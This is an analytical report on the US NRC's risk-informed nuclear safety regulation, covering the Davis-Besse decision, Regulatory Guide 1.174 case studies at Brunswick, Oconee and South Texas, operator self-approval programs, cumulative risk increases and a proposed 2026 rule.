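### Three verdicts on the five principles

NRC staff assessed the same seven weeks of operation three times. The first assessment was in September 2001. The second came in December 2002, when the agency gave FirstEnergy a written explanation of its decision, based on what the staff had known at the time of that decision. The third was the regional office's report of February 2003, which was written with hindsight.

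| Principle | September 2001 | December 2002 | February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Met | Met, because inspections followed the engineering code | Not met, because the cooling system had leaked for a long time |
| Defense in depth | Not met, because inspections could miss cracks | Met, because all three barriers were intact and reliable | Not met, because poor maintenance had weakened it |
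| Safety margins | Not met, for the same reason | Met, because even the largest known cracks left considerable strength | Not met, because the vessel depended on its lining |
| Small increase in risk | Not met, because the estimate was nearly unacceptable and very uncertain | Met, at 5 × 10^-6 | Not met |
| Monitoring | Not met, because inspections could miss cracks | Not relevant to such a short period | Not met, because nothing ensured that anyone would track leaks |

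GAO reported that during the autumn of 2001 the staff also came to doubt that the plant met the compliance principle. The NRC disputed this.

Two of the reasons the NRC gave in December 2002 are weak even without hindsight. It counted the reactor cooling system as an intact barrier, but the inspection was meant to find out whether the system was intact. It also called monitoring irrelevant to a decision covering about six weeks, although the inspection FirstEnergy wanted to postpone was a form of monitoring.

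### The criticism and the NRC's defense

The NRC's Inspector General investigated first and reported on December 30, 2002, that the delay was largely due to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The investigation also found that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant.

Nine days later, the agency's chairman replied for the Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), rejecting four of the Inspector General's five findings and accepting the fifth only in part. Meserve argued that the staff had put safety first and had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. He said that the NRC had always allowed for inspections after December 31 if an operator could justify them, and that the cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning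 quarterbacking" to fault the decision because of corrosion the staff did not know about. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions.

GAO's criticism was narrower. It objected to how the NRC had reached the decision but did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew and the fact that no accident happened. The NRC had kept no record of the key meetings or of how FirstEnergy's offer changed the staff's view of the five principles, and its written explanation came a year late. GAO found no evidence in the files to support or refute the claim that money had driven the decision.

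The NRC also argued that it had to rely on operators for complete and accurate information. Its own review found that FirstEnergy's account of the plant in 2001 was inconsistent with what investigators later learned. The NRC argued, correctly, that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion. The damage had built up over at least four years, so the larger failure was in the NRC's inspections over that period. Meserve's point about the cracks is less convincing as a defense of the analysis, because it shows only that the staff were right about the part of the problem they had modeled.

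### Whether the guide suited the decision

The NRC defended its use of Regulatory Guide 1.174 by saying that the guide combines risk estimates with engineering judgment. Applying the guide's five principles did lead the staff to examine the right subjects and to see, in September 2001, that the inspections were inadequate and the risk estimate was very uncertain. But the guide was a poor fit in other ways.

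One problem is the burden of proof. An operator that wants a license amendment has to show that the change is acceptable, and if it fails, the plant continues under its existing rules. In a shutdown decision, the plant keeps running unless the NRC acts. This difference mattered when Sheron asked his two questions, because three people would not accept the February date but none would say that the plant was unsafe. The NRC had also chosen December 31 without any risk analysis, so the staff struggled to explain why that date was safer than a later one.

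A second problem is which base risk to use. Compared with a plant with sound nozzles, the cracks are a large increase. If the base is the plant as it really was, the cracks are already in the total. Adding the staff's 5.4 × 10^-5 to the NRC model's mean CDF of 5.1 × 10^-5 gives a total of about 1.05 × 10^-4, just over the limit. Waiting seven weeks would then cause almost no increase, since the plant would stay as risky as it already was. The two-part test was designed for proposed changes and does not specify which base to use.

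GAO also pointed out that the NRC had not explained how to weigh the principles against one another or what to do when a plant failed some of them. Some officials relied heavily on the risk estimate, one ignored it, and Sheron treated it as a rough check that mattered only if the figure was extreme.

### What changed afterward

An internal review team made 51 recommendations, and NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From February 2003 the agency required operators to examine their vessel heads more thoroughly. It also trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and revised its guidance on checking whether operators find and fix their own problems. The review team recommended better documentation of decisions like the one on Davis-Besse but did not examine in detail how the NRC had made that decision.

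GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how much weight to give each factor. The NRC refused, saying that existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers should decide the rest. It later adopted an internal procedure, LIC-504, for risk-informed decisions about problems that emerge at operating plants.

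In the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC presumes that a plant is consistent with defense in depth before a proposed change. If the plant does not comply with its licensing basis, or new information shows that the licensing basis is deficient, the operator should ensure that the plant meets existing requirements and address any violations. The NRC cites reactor vessel inspection as an example of a program that compensates for a limitation in a plant's design.

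## What operators have used the guidelines for

Some operators have used the guidelines to support a change in how they run a plant, such as testing less often. Others have used them to support a request to leave a plant as it is when the rules call for an expensive correction. The table shows four NRC decisions at three plants. The base risk for Oconee covers only equipment faults and fires.

| Request | Base risk | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | Region | Decision |
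|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunswick, North Carolina: test the containment for leaks every 15 years instead of every 10 | LERF 5.5 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-7 | II, because of LERF | Approved, 2020 |
| Oconee, South Carolina: keep features that broke the fire rules, and add a backup cooling system | CDF 8 × 10^-5; LERF 4 × 10^-6 | −3 × 10^-5 | −1 × 10^-6 (Units 1 and 2); −3 × 10^-7 (Unit 3) | Decrease | Approved, 2010 |
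| Oconee: finish the backup system two to three years late | As above | 4 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-6 (Units 1 and 2); 7 × 10^-7 (Unit 3) | I | Refused, 2013 |
| South Texas Project: keep insulation that could clog the emergency cooling | Not needed for a very small increase | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-10 | III | Approved, 2017 |

### Testing the containment for leaks less often

Operators test a containment for leaks by sealing it, pumping in air and measuring how fast the air escapes. The reactor has to be shut down for this, so they prefer to do it infrequently. Testing less often has little effect on the chance of core damage, but a leak could go unnoticed for longer, and a core damage accident during that time could cause a large release. Requests to test less often therefore depend mainly on LERF.

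At Brunswick, the NRC first considered accidents caused by equipment faults and internal floods. For these, ΔLERF was about 6 × 10^-8, in Region III. Including fires and high winds raised ΔLERF about sevenfold and put the request in Region II, where the plant's total LERF also mattered. The request passed because the total was below 10^-5, but an operator whose model left out fires and high winds would not have checked the total.

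The NRC required little precision for this kind of request. It accepted the lowest capability category in the PRA standard, and an order-of-magnitude estimate for fires and external hazards. Brunswick's fire model had gone through a full peer review, so its figures were probably better than the minimum. But the plant's total LERF was within a factor of two of the limit, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is too imprecise to show that such a plant is below the limit.

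Brunswick also had to calculate ΔCDF, because some of its emergency pumps rely on containment pressure, which a leak would reduce. The effect on CDF was tiny.

The NRC also checked the leak-test request against two other numerical limits. The total added radiation dose across the surrounding population was about 0.005 person-rem per year, far below the limit of 1. The chance that the containment fails if the core is damaged rose by 1.2 percentage points against a limit of 1.5, which was closer to its limit than any other risk figure in the application. This limit does not depend on how rare core damage is, so it protects the containment as a separate layer of defense even at a plant with a very low CDF.

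The rest of the case came from the plant's record. Both units had passed their last two leakage tests, which allow the containment to lose no more than 0.5 percent of its air by weight per day. Unit 2's 2015 result was 0.48 percent, but the NRC explained that an outdated calculation method had inflated it and that the current method would put it closer to 0.30. The operator would also continue to inspect the structure and test the seals and valves where most past leaks have occurred.

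The operator measured the increase from the original schedule of three tests in ten years, although Brunswick had already moved to one test in ten years. If the chance of an undetected leak grows in proportion to the interval, the step from 10 to 15 years accounts for about 43 percent of the reported increase. Measuring from the original schedule prevents an operator from reaching a long interval through several steps that each look small.

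In 2008, the NRC accepted the industry's general method for 15-year intervals, with conditions. It has approved similar requests at other plants, including Limerick in Pennsylvania and Monticello in Minnesota.

### Fire protection at Oconee

In 2004 the NRC began letting operators adopt NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard, as an alternative to its prescriptive fire rules. Operators that adopted it could use fire models and risk estimates to justify departures from the old requirements. Each plant needed a license amendment to switch. Duke Energy's Oconee plant, which has three reactors, was one of the first to do so.

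Duke found more than 200 places where Oconee did not meet the existing fire rules, and it chose not to correct most of them. According to the NRC's *Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3, Denial of Amendment Request* (2013), leaving these uncorrected added between 6 × 10^-6 and 8 × 10^-6 to each reactor's CDF. Duke offset this increase with a new backup system called protected service water. The three reactors share a turbine building, where a large fire could disable important electrical equipment. The new system would have its own building, pump and power supply, and would lower each reactor's CDF by about 4 × 10^-5, several times the increase.

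The offset made Oconee's total risk much less important to the decision. Equipment faults and fires alone gave a CDF of 8 × 10^-5, and earthquakes, tornadoes and external floods would have added to that. Without the new system, the request would have been in Region II, and Duke would have had to show that the total CDF was below 10^-4. Because the net change was a decrease, Duke did not need to report it.

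The offset also shortened the review. The NRC staff had found numerous problems with Duke's fire model, but they stopped once they were satisfied that correcting the problems would not turn such a large decrease in risk into an increase. This was a reasonable use of their time, but it meant that a plant close to the total limit kept a fire model with known defects. Duke still had not fixed the defects two years later.

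Duke had told the NRC in 2006 that it would install the system by the end of 2010 to protect the plant against tornadoes and burst pipes. In 2008, it counted the same system as an offset for fire risk. If the NRC had treated the promised system as part of the base plant, the fire request would have counted as an increase of up to 8 × 10^-6. The system made Oconee safer, but the public should have received that benefit even without the fire request.

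### The refusal at Oconee and its effect

The NRC approved the move to NFPA 805 in December 2010, on condition that Duke finish the new system by January 1, 2013. In July 2012 Duke asked for two more years, and in November it said it would need a third year.

Although Duke did not present this as a risk-informed request, the NRC staff applied Regulatory Guide 1.174 because their 2010 approval had depended on the risk reduction. They reasoned that from January 2013 the licensing basis included a working backup system, so a delay amounted to removing it. That would raise CDF by 4 × 10^-5 from fires alone, four times the guide's normal maximum for any plant and 40 times its maximum for a plant above the total CDF limit. The NRC refused the request on January 15, 2013.

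This calculation compared Oconee without the system to Oconee as it would have been with the system installed. The delay changed nothing physically, since Oconee would have continued to run without the system. The NRC's choice of base is still the better one for an offset, because otherwise an operator could win approval by promising an improvement, fail to build it, and then report that the failure had not increased risk.

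The choice makes the reported total harder to interpret. Duke's fire model included the planned system. If the total of 8 × 10^-5 also included it, the plant was then running with a CDF of about 1.2 × 10^-4, which is over the limit.

The plant stayed open after the refusal. In July 2013 the NRC (2013) cited Duke for violating its license and ordered it to complete Oconee's move to NFPA 805 on a new schedule, by 2016. Duke had added temporary fire precautions and put more resources into the project, so the agency did not fine it. In February 2017 the NRC (2017) confirmed that Duke had done everything the order required.

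The final date was therefore close to the one Duke had asked for. The main difference was that Duke had to meet legally binding interim deadlines or risk a fine, and some of those deadlines brought safety improvements before 2016. When a system is late, a regulator that is unwilling to shut the plant down has to negotiate a new date, even if it has refused to approve the delay.

### Debris at South Texas

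After a large pipe break, escaping water and steam would tear insulation off nearby pipes. The emergency pumps would later draw water from the containment floor through strainers. Insulation fibers could clog the strainers, or pass through them and block the flow of water to the fuel. The NRC identified this as a safety issue for pressurized water reactors in 1996. In 2004 it asked their operators to show that emergency cooling would still work.

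The operator of the South Texas Project, which has two reactors, replaced its 56-square-foot strainers with 1,880-square-foot ones and tested them. The tests assumed that a pipe break would strip insulation within seven times the diameter of the break. The accepted figure then rose to 17 times the diameter, so the tests no longer covered the largest breaks. Under the deterministic rules, the operator would have had to remove much of the insulation. Billings, Kaspar and Kee estimate in *Generic Safety Issue 191* that keeping it saved about $43 million and spared workers a combined radiation dose of 176 rem.

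The operator first tried to model the whole problem realistically, from the break through the movement of debris to the cooling of the fuel. By the end of the project, four universities, a national laboratory and several companies were involved. But the NRC staff doubted the formulas for how debris restricts flow, and resolving the uncertainty could have required years of further tests.

In 2015 the operator submitted a simpler method. If a break would produce less fine fiber than the about 192 pounds the strainers had handled in a test, the operator used the ordinary deterministic analysis. It assumed that any larger amount would damage the core. Only 53 of about 628 possible break locations could produce that much. The operator added up the frequencies of breaks large enough to do so to get a ΔCDF of 1.5 × 10^-7.

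The second method was less realistic but easier to defend, because it treated a partly clogged strainer as a failure, so nobody had to agree on exactly how one would behave. The result still depended on the estimated frequency of large pipe breaks, which came from a study that combined expert judgments. If the true frequencies were seven times the estimates, the result would move into Region II, so the operator tested the range of estimates in the study.

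South Texas also needed an exemption, because the NRC interpreted its emergency cooling rules as requiring a deterministic analysis. The NRC's *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017) granted one for the large breaks that the tests did not cover. The agency found that the request met all five principles and that the operator could achieve the purpose of the rules without following them strictly. The deterministic rules still apply to all other breaks.

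The calculated increase in risk was the difference between the plant with its insulation and a hypothetical plant in which debris caused no harm. As at Oconee, it did not come from altering the plant. In effect, the operator used the guidelines to judge whether a known problem added little enough risk to be left in place.

### Why refusals seem to be rare

Oconee is a clear example of a refusal based on the guidelines, and others seem to be uncommon. The number of refusals understates the limits' effect, because operators can withdraw a request, scale it back, or never submit it.

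There is good evidence that operators screen their own requests. In 2011 the South Texas team made an early estimate of the risk from debris to decide whether to continue its project. The estimate was 5 × 10^-7, well within Region III, and the team went ahead. A result of 5 × 10^-5 would probably have ended the project before any request reached the NRC. For leak tests, the NRC has published the method and the limits, so an operator can find out whether it will pass before it applies.

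Some requests fell well below the limits. South Texas's increase in CDF was 15 percent of the limit for a very small increase. Brunswick came closer, with a ΔLERF at about 40 percent of the larger limit on increases and a total LERF at 55 percent of the limit on the total. If its total LERF had been twice as high, the NRC would not normally have considered the request.

The cost of the analysis may deter more requests than the limits do. Billings and colleagues report that South Texas answered just over 390 formal questions from the NRC, and that the review took four years from the first application. The estimated risk stayed well inside Region III throughout the project, and the long dispute was about whether the NRC could trust the estimate. An operator expecting a modest saving might not start such a process even if its change were plainly safe.

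The limits are working if they lead operators to drop bad proposals, even though the NRC rarely refuses anything. But if most proposals would have been far below any sensible limit, the limits have had little effect, and a few approvals are not evidence that they are set at the right level. The cases here include examples of both, and settling whether the limits work would require a record of the proposals that operators abandoned.

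### A faster route for very small issues

The NRC has since created a faster review for issues with very little effect on safety, called the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) describes how an operator can show that its case qualifies. The process suits a plant that does not meet a requirement when fixing the problem would be expensive and barely reduce risk. The operator calculates the difference in risk between the plant as it is and the plant in full compliance.

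| | Ordinary review, Region III | Faster process |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCDF | Less than 10^-6 | Less than 10^-7 |
| ΔLERF | Less than 10^-7 | Less than 10^-8 |
| Total risk | Matters only if there are signs that it is high | Must be below 10^-4 for CDF and 10^-5 for LERF with the change included |
| Precautions that offset the increase | The operator may include them in the calculation | The operator may not include them |
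| Changes to technical specifications | Allowed | Not allowed |

The faster process is stricter than Region III in every row. A plant with a CDF of 1.2 × 10^-4 cannot use the faster process for an increase of 5 × 10^-8, although the NRC could consider an increase more than ten times larger under the ordinary review. The faster process also applies its limit on total risk to the plant's risk after the change, while Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses the risk before the change.

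None of the requests in the first table would have qualified. South Texas came closest, but its ΔCDF was 50 percent over the limit. At Brunswick, the leak-test interval is part of the technical specifications, and ΔLERF was about 40 times the limit.

The operator also has to answer screening questions about whether the issue makes accidents more frequent or their consequences worse, makes equipment or staff less reliable, or weakens the barriers, defense in depth or safety margins. A panel with expertise in plant operations, design, safety analysis, risk assessment and licensing reviews the answers. If the panel finds more than a minimal effect on any of these, the issue does not qualify, however low the calculated risk. If it finds a minimal adverse effect, the operator must consider lasting measures to reduce it, such as a permanent change in procedures.

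The panel consists of the operator's own experts, and a simple majority can settle a disagreement. That is a weak safeguard by itself, since they work for the company that wants to avoid the expense. The NRC receives a summary of their reasons and still decides on the application. The operator must also have a risk model that the NRC has already accepted for a demanding use, normally a program in which the operator sets its own repair times.

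A limit of 10^-7 makes more sense as an allowance for error than as a difference the available models can resolve. In 1997 the NRC staff thought that 10^-6 was about the smallest difference a PRA could resolve. With the lower limit, the true increase could be ten times what the operator calculated and the change would still be in Region III.

### Grading faults that inspectors find

The NRC uses the same powers of ten to grade violations and other failings it finds at operating plants. Its Significance Determination Process assigns each finding a color. For findings that affect the risk of core damage, the color depends mainly on how much the fault raised CDF.

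| Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | If an operator proposes it | If inspectors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^-6 | Region III | Green: very low significance |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Region II | White: low to moderate significance |
| 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Region I | Yellow: substantial significance |
| More than 10^-4 | Region I | Red: high significance |

The corresponding values for LERF are ten times lower, as in the guide. A shared scale makes it easier to compare a planned increase in risk with an accidental one, but the NRC uses the regions to help decide whether to allow a change, and the colors to decide how closely to supervise an operator after the plant has already run with a fault. The color scale therefore has to continue above 10^-5, where the NRC stops considering proposals under the guide.

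The plant's total risk does not affect the color. A fault that adds 3 × 10^-6 to the CDF is White whether the plant's CDF is 10^-5 or 2 × 10^-4. If the plants requested a planned change of that size, the NRC would consider the first plant's request and normally reject the second's. Ignoring total risk makes sense when judging how serious a lapse was, because an operator should not receive a milder grade for the same mistake just because its plant was already safer.

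How long a risk increase lasts also matters. A fault that adds 10^-5 per year to the chance of core damage, and that the operator repairs after one year, adds a total chance of 1 in 100,000. A permanent change of the same size at a plant with 20 years left to run adds a total chance of 1 in 5,000. An increase that calls for only a moderate response to a past fault can therefore be far too high to approve as a permanent change.

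Analysts who study a past fault can also take into account which other equipment was actually out of service at the time. When a relief valve at South Texas Unit 1 was out of order, a second relief valve was also unavailable at various times because of testing and maintenance. The NRC included these overlaps when it calculated that the fault had added 5.6 × 10^-7 to the chance of core damage. Its model left out fires, so the true figure was probably higher. For a planned change, analysts have to use averages because nobody knows which other equipment will be out of service.

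Finally, an operator cannot leave a fault alone just because the finding is Green. The NRC's *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station* (2016) records a Green finding that was also a violation of NRC requirements. Operators have to correct violations even when the added risk is very low, and an operator that wants to keep the fault permanently needs the NRC's approval. Zoulis and Kichline list inspection findings among the issues that can go through the faster process, but only if the increase in CDF is below 10^-7, a tenth of the upper limit for Green.

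## Self-approved changes and the build-up of small increases

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 6 × 10^-5 and its operator makes a series of changes that each add 9 × 10^-7. Each change is in Region III. After 44 of them the CDF is 9.96 × 10^-5, and the 45th takes it to 1.005 × 10^-4, just over the total limit. At four changes a year, reaching that point takes about 11 years.

A plant over the total limit can still propose very small increases, though it may face harder questions. At the same pace, the plant would pass 2 × 10^-4 with the 156th change, after 39 years. If each change instead added a larger increase of 9 × 10^-6, the fifth would take the plant to 1.05 × 10^-4, and the NRC would not normally consider a sixth of that size.

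This gives operators a reason to divide a change into pieces. A plant with a CDF of 2 × 10^-4 cannot normally get approval for a reduction in pump testing that adds 4 × 10^-6 to its CDF. If it relaxed the tests for a few pumps at a time in five steps of 8 × 10^-7, each step would be in Region III. Reviewers might well object if they noticed the pattern, but they would have to rely on judgment because each step would pass the numerical test.

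### What the NRC expects operators to track

The Commission approved the exception for very small increases in 1998 on the condition that their cumulative effect be tracked. In the current guide, the NRC asks operators to understand each application in light of earlier ones, ideally using a risk model that already includes them. It also wants evidence that operators use their models to find worthwhile risk reductions as well as to justify increases.

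An analyst who uses an out-of-date model can miss how changes combine. Suppose a plant needs at least one of two pumps 0.005 times a year, each pump fails independently one time in 100, and the core is damaged if both fail. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 5 × 10^-7 per year. Testing the first pump less often doubles its failure probability and adds 5 × 10^-7. If the analyst uses the original model to assess the same change to the second pump, it also appears to add 5 × 10^-7. With both changes in place, the frequency is 2 × 10^-6, so the true increase is 1.5 × 10^-6, rather than the 10^-6 found by adding the two estimates.

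For each change not yet in the model, the operator records the calculated ΔCDF and ΔLERF, the equipment and procedures affected, any qualitative arguments, the precautions it promised, and the monitoring results.

| What the NRC asks for | When it applies | Whether it can stop a change |
|---|---|---|
| A base PRA that includes earlier changes | Whenever the operator relies on the PRA | Only through the total limit, which normally blocks Region II changes at plants above it |
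| A record of changes not yet in the model | Every risk-informed application | Not by itself |
| The cumulative effect of earlier changes, and the trend in CDF and LERF | When a result approaches or slightly exceeds a guideline | Not by itself, but reviewers can weigh it |
| A list of earlier changes that reduced risk | Optional | No |

The NRC sets no numerical limit on the sum of past increases or on how fast a plant's risk may rise. Reviewers can refuse an application because of the trend, but the operator cannot know in advance what trend they would consider too steep.

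The record covers only changes that the operator sent to the NRC for approval. A change the operator made on its own authority does not have to appear in it, so that change affects later decisions only once the operator has added it to the risk model.

Updating the model makes the total risk more accurate, but it also absorbs earlier increases into the new base, and the next increase is measured only from there. A plant that began at 10^-5 could rise almost tenfold without reaching the total limit, and the latest base figure alone would not show the rise. The NRC avoided this with the leak tests at Brunswick, where the operator measured the increase from the original test schedule.

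### Firm limits where no one reviews the change

The NRC can treat the boundaries between regions as approximate because its staff examine each application. Under self-approval, the operator applies an agreed test and makes the change without case-by-case approval, so no NRC staff member exercises that discretion. The NRC therefore says that an operator should not count the guidelines as met if its result exceeds them. The operator can still send the change to the NRC with more information and ask for approval in the ordinary way.

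This means the operator can no longer argue for leniency, but it also removes some scrutiny. In an ordinary application, reviewers would look more closely at a ΔCDF of 9.9 × 10^-7 because it is so near the boundary. In self-approval, the same figure, calculated by an analyst who works for the company that wants the change, passes unless an inspector later chooses to examine it.

The NRC has tried to manage this in two standing programs. In both, the agency approves a method once, through a license amendment, and the operator then makes individual decisions under it. The methods come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

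### Deciding how often to test equipment

Under a surveillance frequency control program, the NRC lets the operator move most test intervals out of the technical specifications and into a document the operator controls. The operator can then change an interval by following the institute's method, NEI 04-10, which has numerical criteria for each change and for all changes combined.

| Test | CDF, per reactor-year | LERF, per reactor-year |
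|---|---|---|
| Increase from one change | Below 10^-6 | Below 10^-7 |
| Increase from all changes under the program | Below 10^-5 | Below 10^-6 |
| Plant's total risk | Below 10^-4 | Below 10^-5 |

For the plant at 6 × 10^-5, the cumulative test takes effect far below the total limit on CDF. Eleven changes of 9 × 10^-7 add 9.9 × 10^-6, which is allowed, and bring the CDF to 6.99 × 10^-5. A twelfth would bring the sum of the increases to 1.08 × 10^-5, so the operator would have to choose a shorter interval, drop the change or ask the NRC. The single-change test would also reject a first change of 2 × 10^-6, even though the cumulative allowance was untouched.

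NRC staff reviewing these programs have interpreted the cumulative test as a comparison with the intervals in force before the program began. The operator therefore cannot reset the accumulated risk increase to zero by updating the PRA.

The one exception is that, once the operator has updated its model, it may leave out of the sum any change that added less than 5 × 10^-8 to CDF and less than 5 × 10^-9 to LERF. This saves bookkeeping on trivial changes, but two hundred increases of 4.9 × 10^-8 would add nearly 10^-5 to CDF, almost the whole cumulative allowance, although they would still count toward the plant's total CDF.

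If equipment does not appear in the PRA, the operator has to show by a qualitative argument that the effect is negligible, or calculate an upper bound at least ten times lower than the limit for one change. A panel of the operator's own experts reviews each proposal, considering defense in depth and the equipment's test history as well as the risk figures. After the change, the operator monitors the equipment and, if it performs badly, shortens the interval again.

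### Letting repair times depend on the plant's condition

The second program, for risk-informed completion times, deals with temporary risk. It is based on NEI 06-09 and lets the operator replace a fixed repair time with a longer one, calculated from which equipment is out of service at the time. The NRC expects an operator with longer repair times to examine the state of the plant before voluntarily taking equipment out of service.

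The limits apply to the added probability of an accident during the repair, which is the increase in yearly frequency multiplied by the length of the repair in years:

- When the added chance of core damage reaches 10^-6, or the added chance of a large early release reaches 10^-7, the operator must take precautions, such as postponing work on backup equipment.
- The extended repair time ends when those figures reach 10^-5 and 10^-6.
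- The repair time can never exceed 30 days, however small the calculated risk.
- The operator may not deliberately put the plant in a condition where CDF reaches 10^-3 per year or LERF reaches 10^-4.

Suppose losing a diesel generator raises the plant's CDF from 6 × 10^-5 to 4.25 × 10^-4 per year. The increase of 3.65 × 10^-4 per year is 10^-6 per day, so the operator must have precautions in place by the end of the first day and has ten days to finish the repair. If a pump also breaks after four days and doubles the added risk, the remaining allowance of 6 × 10^-6 lasts three more days, and the deadline moves up to day seven. The pump failure would not usually shorten a fixed repair time.

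The allowance for one repair is 20 times the limit of 5 × 10^-7 in the NRC's guide on fixed repair times at the time of the Davis-Besse decision. The higher limit is easier to defend when the operator calculates risk from the plant's real condition and takes precautions as the risk builds up, but it makes the result depend more on the model. The 30-day maximum gives some protection if the model is wrong. The program does not cover a damaged reactor vessel, but the Davis-Besse figures show why such a maximum is useful. The staff's estimate of 7 × 10^-6 for seven weeks of operation would have been within the probability limit, but the seven weeks would have exceeded the 30-day maximum.

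Without a further check, an operator could use most of the allowance repeatedly. The operator therefore periodically adds up the risk from running beyond the fixed repair times and compares it with the guidelines for small increases in Regulatory Guide 1.174. In the diesel example, if the fixed time was three days, the seven extra days of a full ten-day repair add 7 × 10^-6. One such repair a year is below 10^-5, but two add 1.4 × 10^-5, which would be in Region I. Because the operator makes this check after the repairs have happened, it can only lead the operator to rely on the program less in future.

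Each program has its own allowance for increases. A plant could use nearly 10^-5 under one and nearly 10^-5 per year under the other, and also make changes through license amendments. Only the total limit applies to the combined effect. An operator using both programs at the plant with a CDF of 6 × 10^-5 could approach 8 × 10^-5 without breaking a rule.

### Whether risk has risen across the fleet

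Most published figures suggest that the risk at US plants has fallen since the NRC issued the guide, but none isolates the effect of the changes the guide allowed.

The industry's evidence comes from its own risk models. In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute reported that the average CDF calculated by operators had fallen substantially since the early 1990s. Some later improvements were clearly real. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered every plant to obtain portable pumps and generators, and many operators installed better seals on their reactor coolant pumps. Oconee's backup cooling system was also a real improvement.

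The NRC also has evidence from precursors, which are events or faults that its analysts estimate had at least a one in a million chance of leading to core damage. In annual reports from around 2020, the agency found a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors over the previous decade. It had rated none as high as 1 in 1,000 since Davis-Besse in 2002, though a windstorm that cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in 2020 came close, at about 8 in 10,000. These figures also depend on a model, but they start from real events and faults. Precursors could still become less frequent while risk rises slightly from equipment that plants have not needed.

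Totals from different years are difficult to compare because the models have changed so much. In the 1990s, many operators modeled mainly equipment faults and internal floods. Adding a detailed fire model can raise a plant's total even if the plant itself hasn't changed. Better data can lower it, either because the equipment has become more reliable or because the old estimate was too pessimistic. The average total of 5 × 10^-5 that Siu and colleagues reported in 2016 is therefore weak evidence of the trend since 1998.

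An operator could separate the two effects by running its current model on the plant as it used to be. The figures below are invented.

| Plant | Model | CDF |
|---|---|---|
| As it was in 1998 | 1998 model | 6 × 10^-5 |
| As it was in 1998 | Current model, with fires added | 9 × 10^-5 |
| As it is now | Current model | 7 × 10^-5 |

The reported CDF has risen by 10^-5, but the plant has become safer by 2 × 10^-5. The reported CDF can also fall when the plant has become less safe.

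Even a real decline in risk would not prove that the small increases were harmless. A plant that adds 3 × 10^-5 to its risk through relaxed requirements and removes 5 × 10^-5 with new equipment is safer than before, but less safe than it would have been with the new equipment alone. That difference matters only if the operator would have bought the equipment anyway, and after Fukushima operators had to buy new equipment.

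### Minor changes under 10 CFR 50.59

Operators have a much older power to approve their own changes under 10 CFR 50.59. They need a license amendment to change the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report only if the change meets one of eight criteria, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Draft Revision to Its Endorsement of Industry Guidance* (2016). Two of the criteria cover more than minimal increases in the likelihood of accidents and equipment malfunctions. The other six cover the consequences of accidents and malfunctions, new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and methods of analysis.

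Operators mostly use engineering judgment to decide what counts as minimal, with help from another Nuclear Energy Institute document, NEI 96-07. Morgan Lewis reports that a 2015 review led the NRC to seek clarifications of that document's guidance on some of the criteria.

The NRC rewrote the regulation in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. According to the NRC, the Commission recognized at the time that the agency might one day develop what it needed to allow risk models.

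Judging a change by its effect on CDF can give a very different answer from judging it by the frequency of one accident. NEI 96-07 normally treats an increase of more than 10 percent in an accident's frequency as more than minimal. Suppose a change would make a minor electrical fault shut a reactor down once every eight years instead of once every ten. The frequency rises by 25 percent, so the operator would normally need an amendment. But if only one such shutdown in a million would lead to core damage, ΔCDF is 2.5 × 10^-8, and an NRC review would probably be a poor use of the agency's time. On the other hand, a change might greatly increase the frequency of a very rare accident with little effect on CDF. The old frequency test then gives a useful warning if the model is wrong about that accident.

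### The proposal of July 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It also called for thresholds that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with a broad proposed rule that also includes changes from its own review. The agency estimates that the package would save it and the industry a net $1.86 billion undiscounted, or about $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate.

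One part would add a new paragraph, 50.59(e), allowing an operator to use a PRA to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase under the two criteria on accidents and malfunctions. The other six criteria would still apply, and the operator could still use the existing methods instead of a PRA. The PRA would have to cover the proposed change fully and be one that the NRC had already accepted for an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins.

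The NRC's explanation of the new paragraph gives no numerical thresholds and refers to draft guidance, DG-1466, for how to apply the paragraph. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) lists the proposed values in its letter on the rule. ΔCDF must be below 5 × 10^-7 and ΔLERF below 5 × 10^-8, both half the Region III limits. "Cumulative risk" must be below 10^-4 for CDF and 10^-5 for LERF.

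Those cumulative values equal the total limits, so the natural reading is that they cap the plant's total risk rather than the sum of its self-approved increases. The difference between these two caps is large. The table compares three routes for a plant that starts at a CDF of 6 × 10^-5 and makes a series of changes, each using 90 percent of the limit for a single change.

| | Amendment in Region III | Surveillance frequency control | Proposed 50.59(e) |
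|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves each change | NRC | Operator | Operator |
| Limit on one increase in CDF | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Limit on the sum of increases | None | 10^-5 | None, on the reading above |
| Limit on total CDF | None, but signs of a high total bring extra questions | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Changes that fit | No fixed number | 11 | 88 |

Halving the limit on one change therefore only doubles the number of changes needed to reach the same total. A safer plant would have even more room for increases. One that began with a CDF of 10^-5 could make almost 200 such changes and end up with nearly ten times its original CDF.

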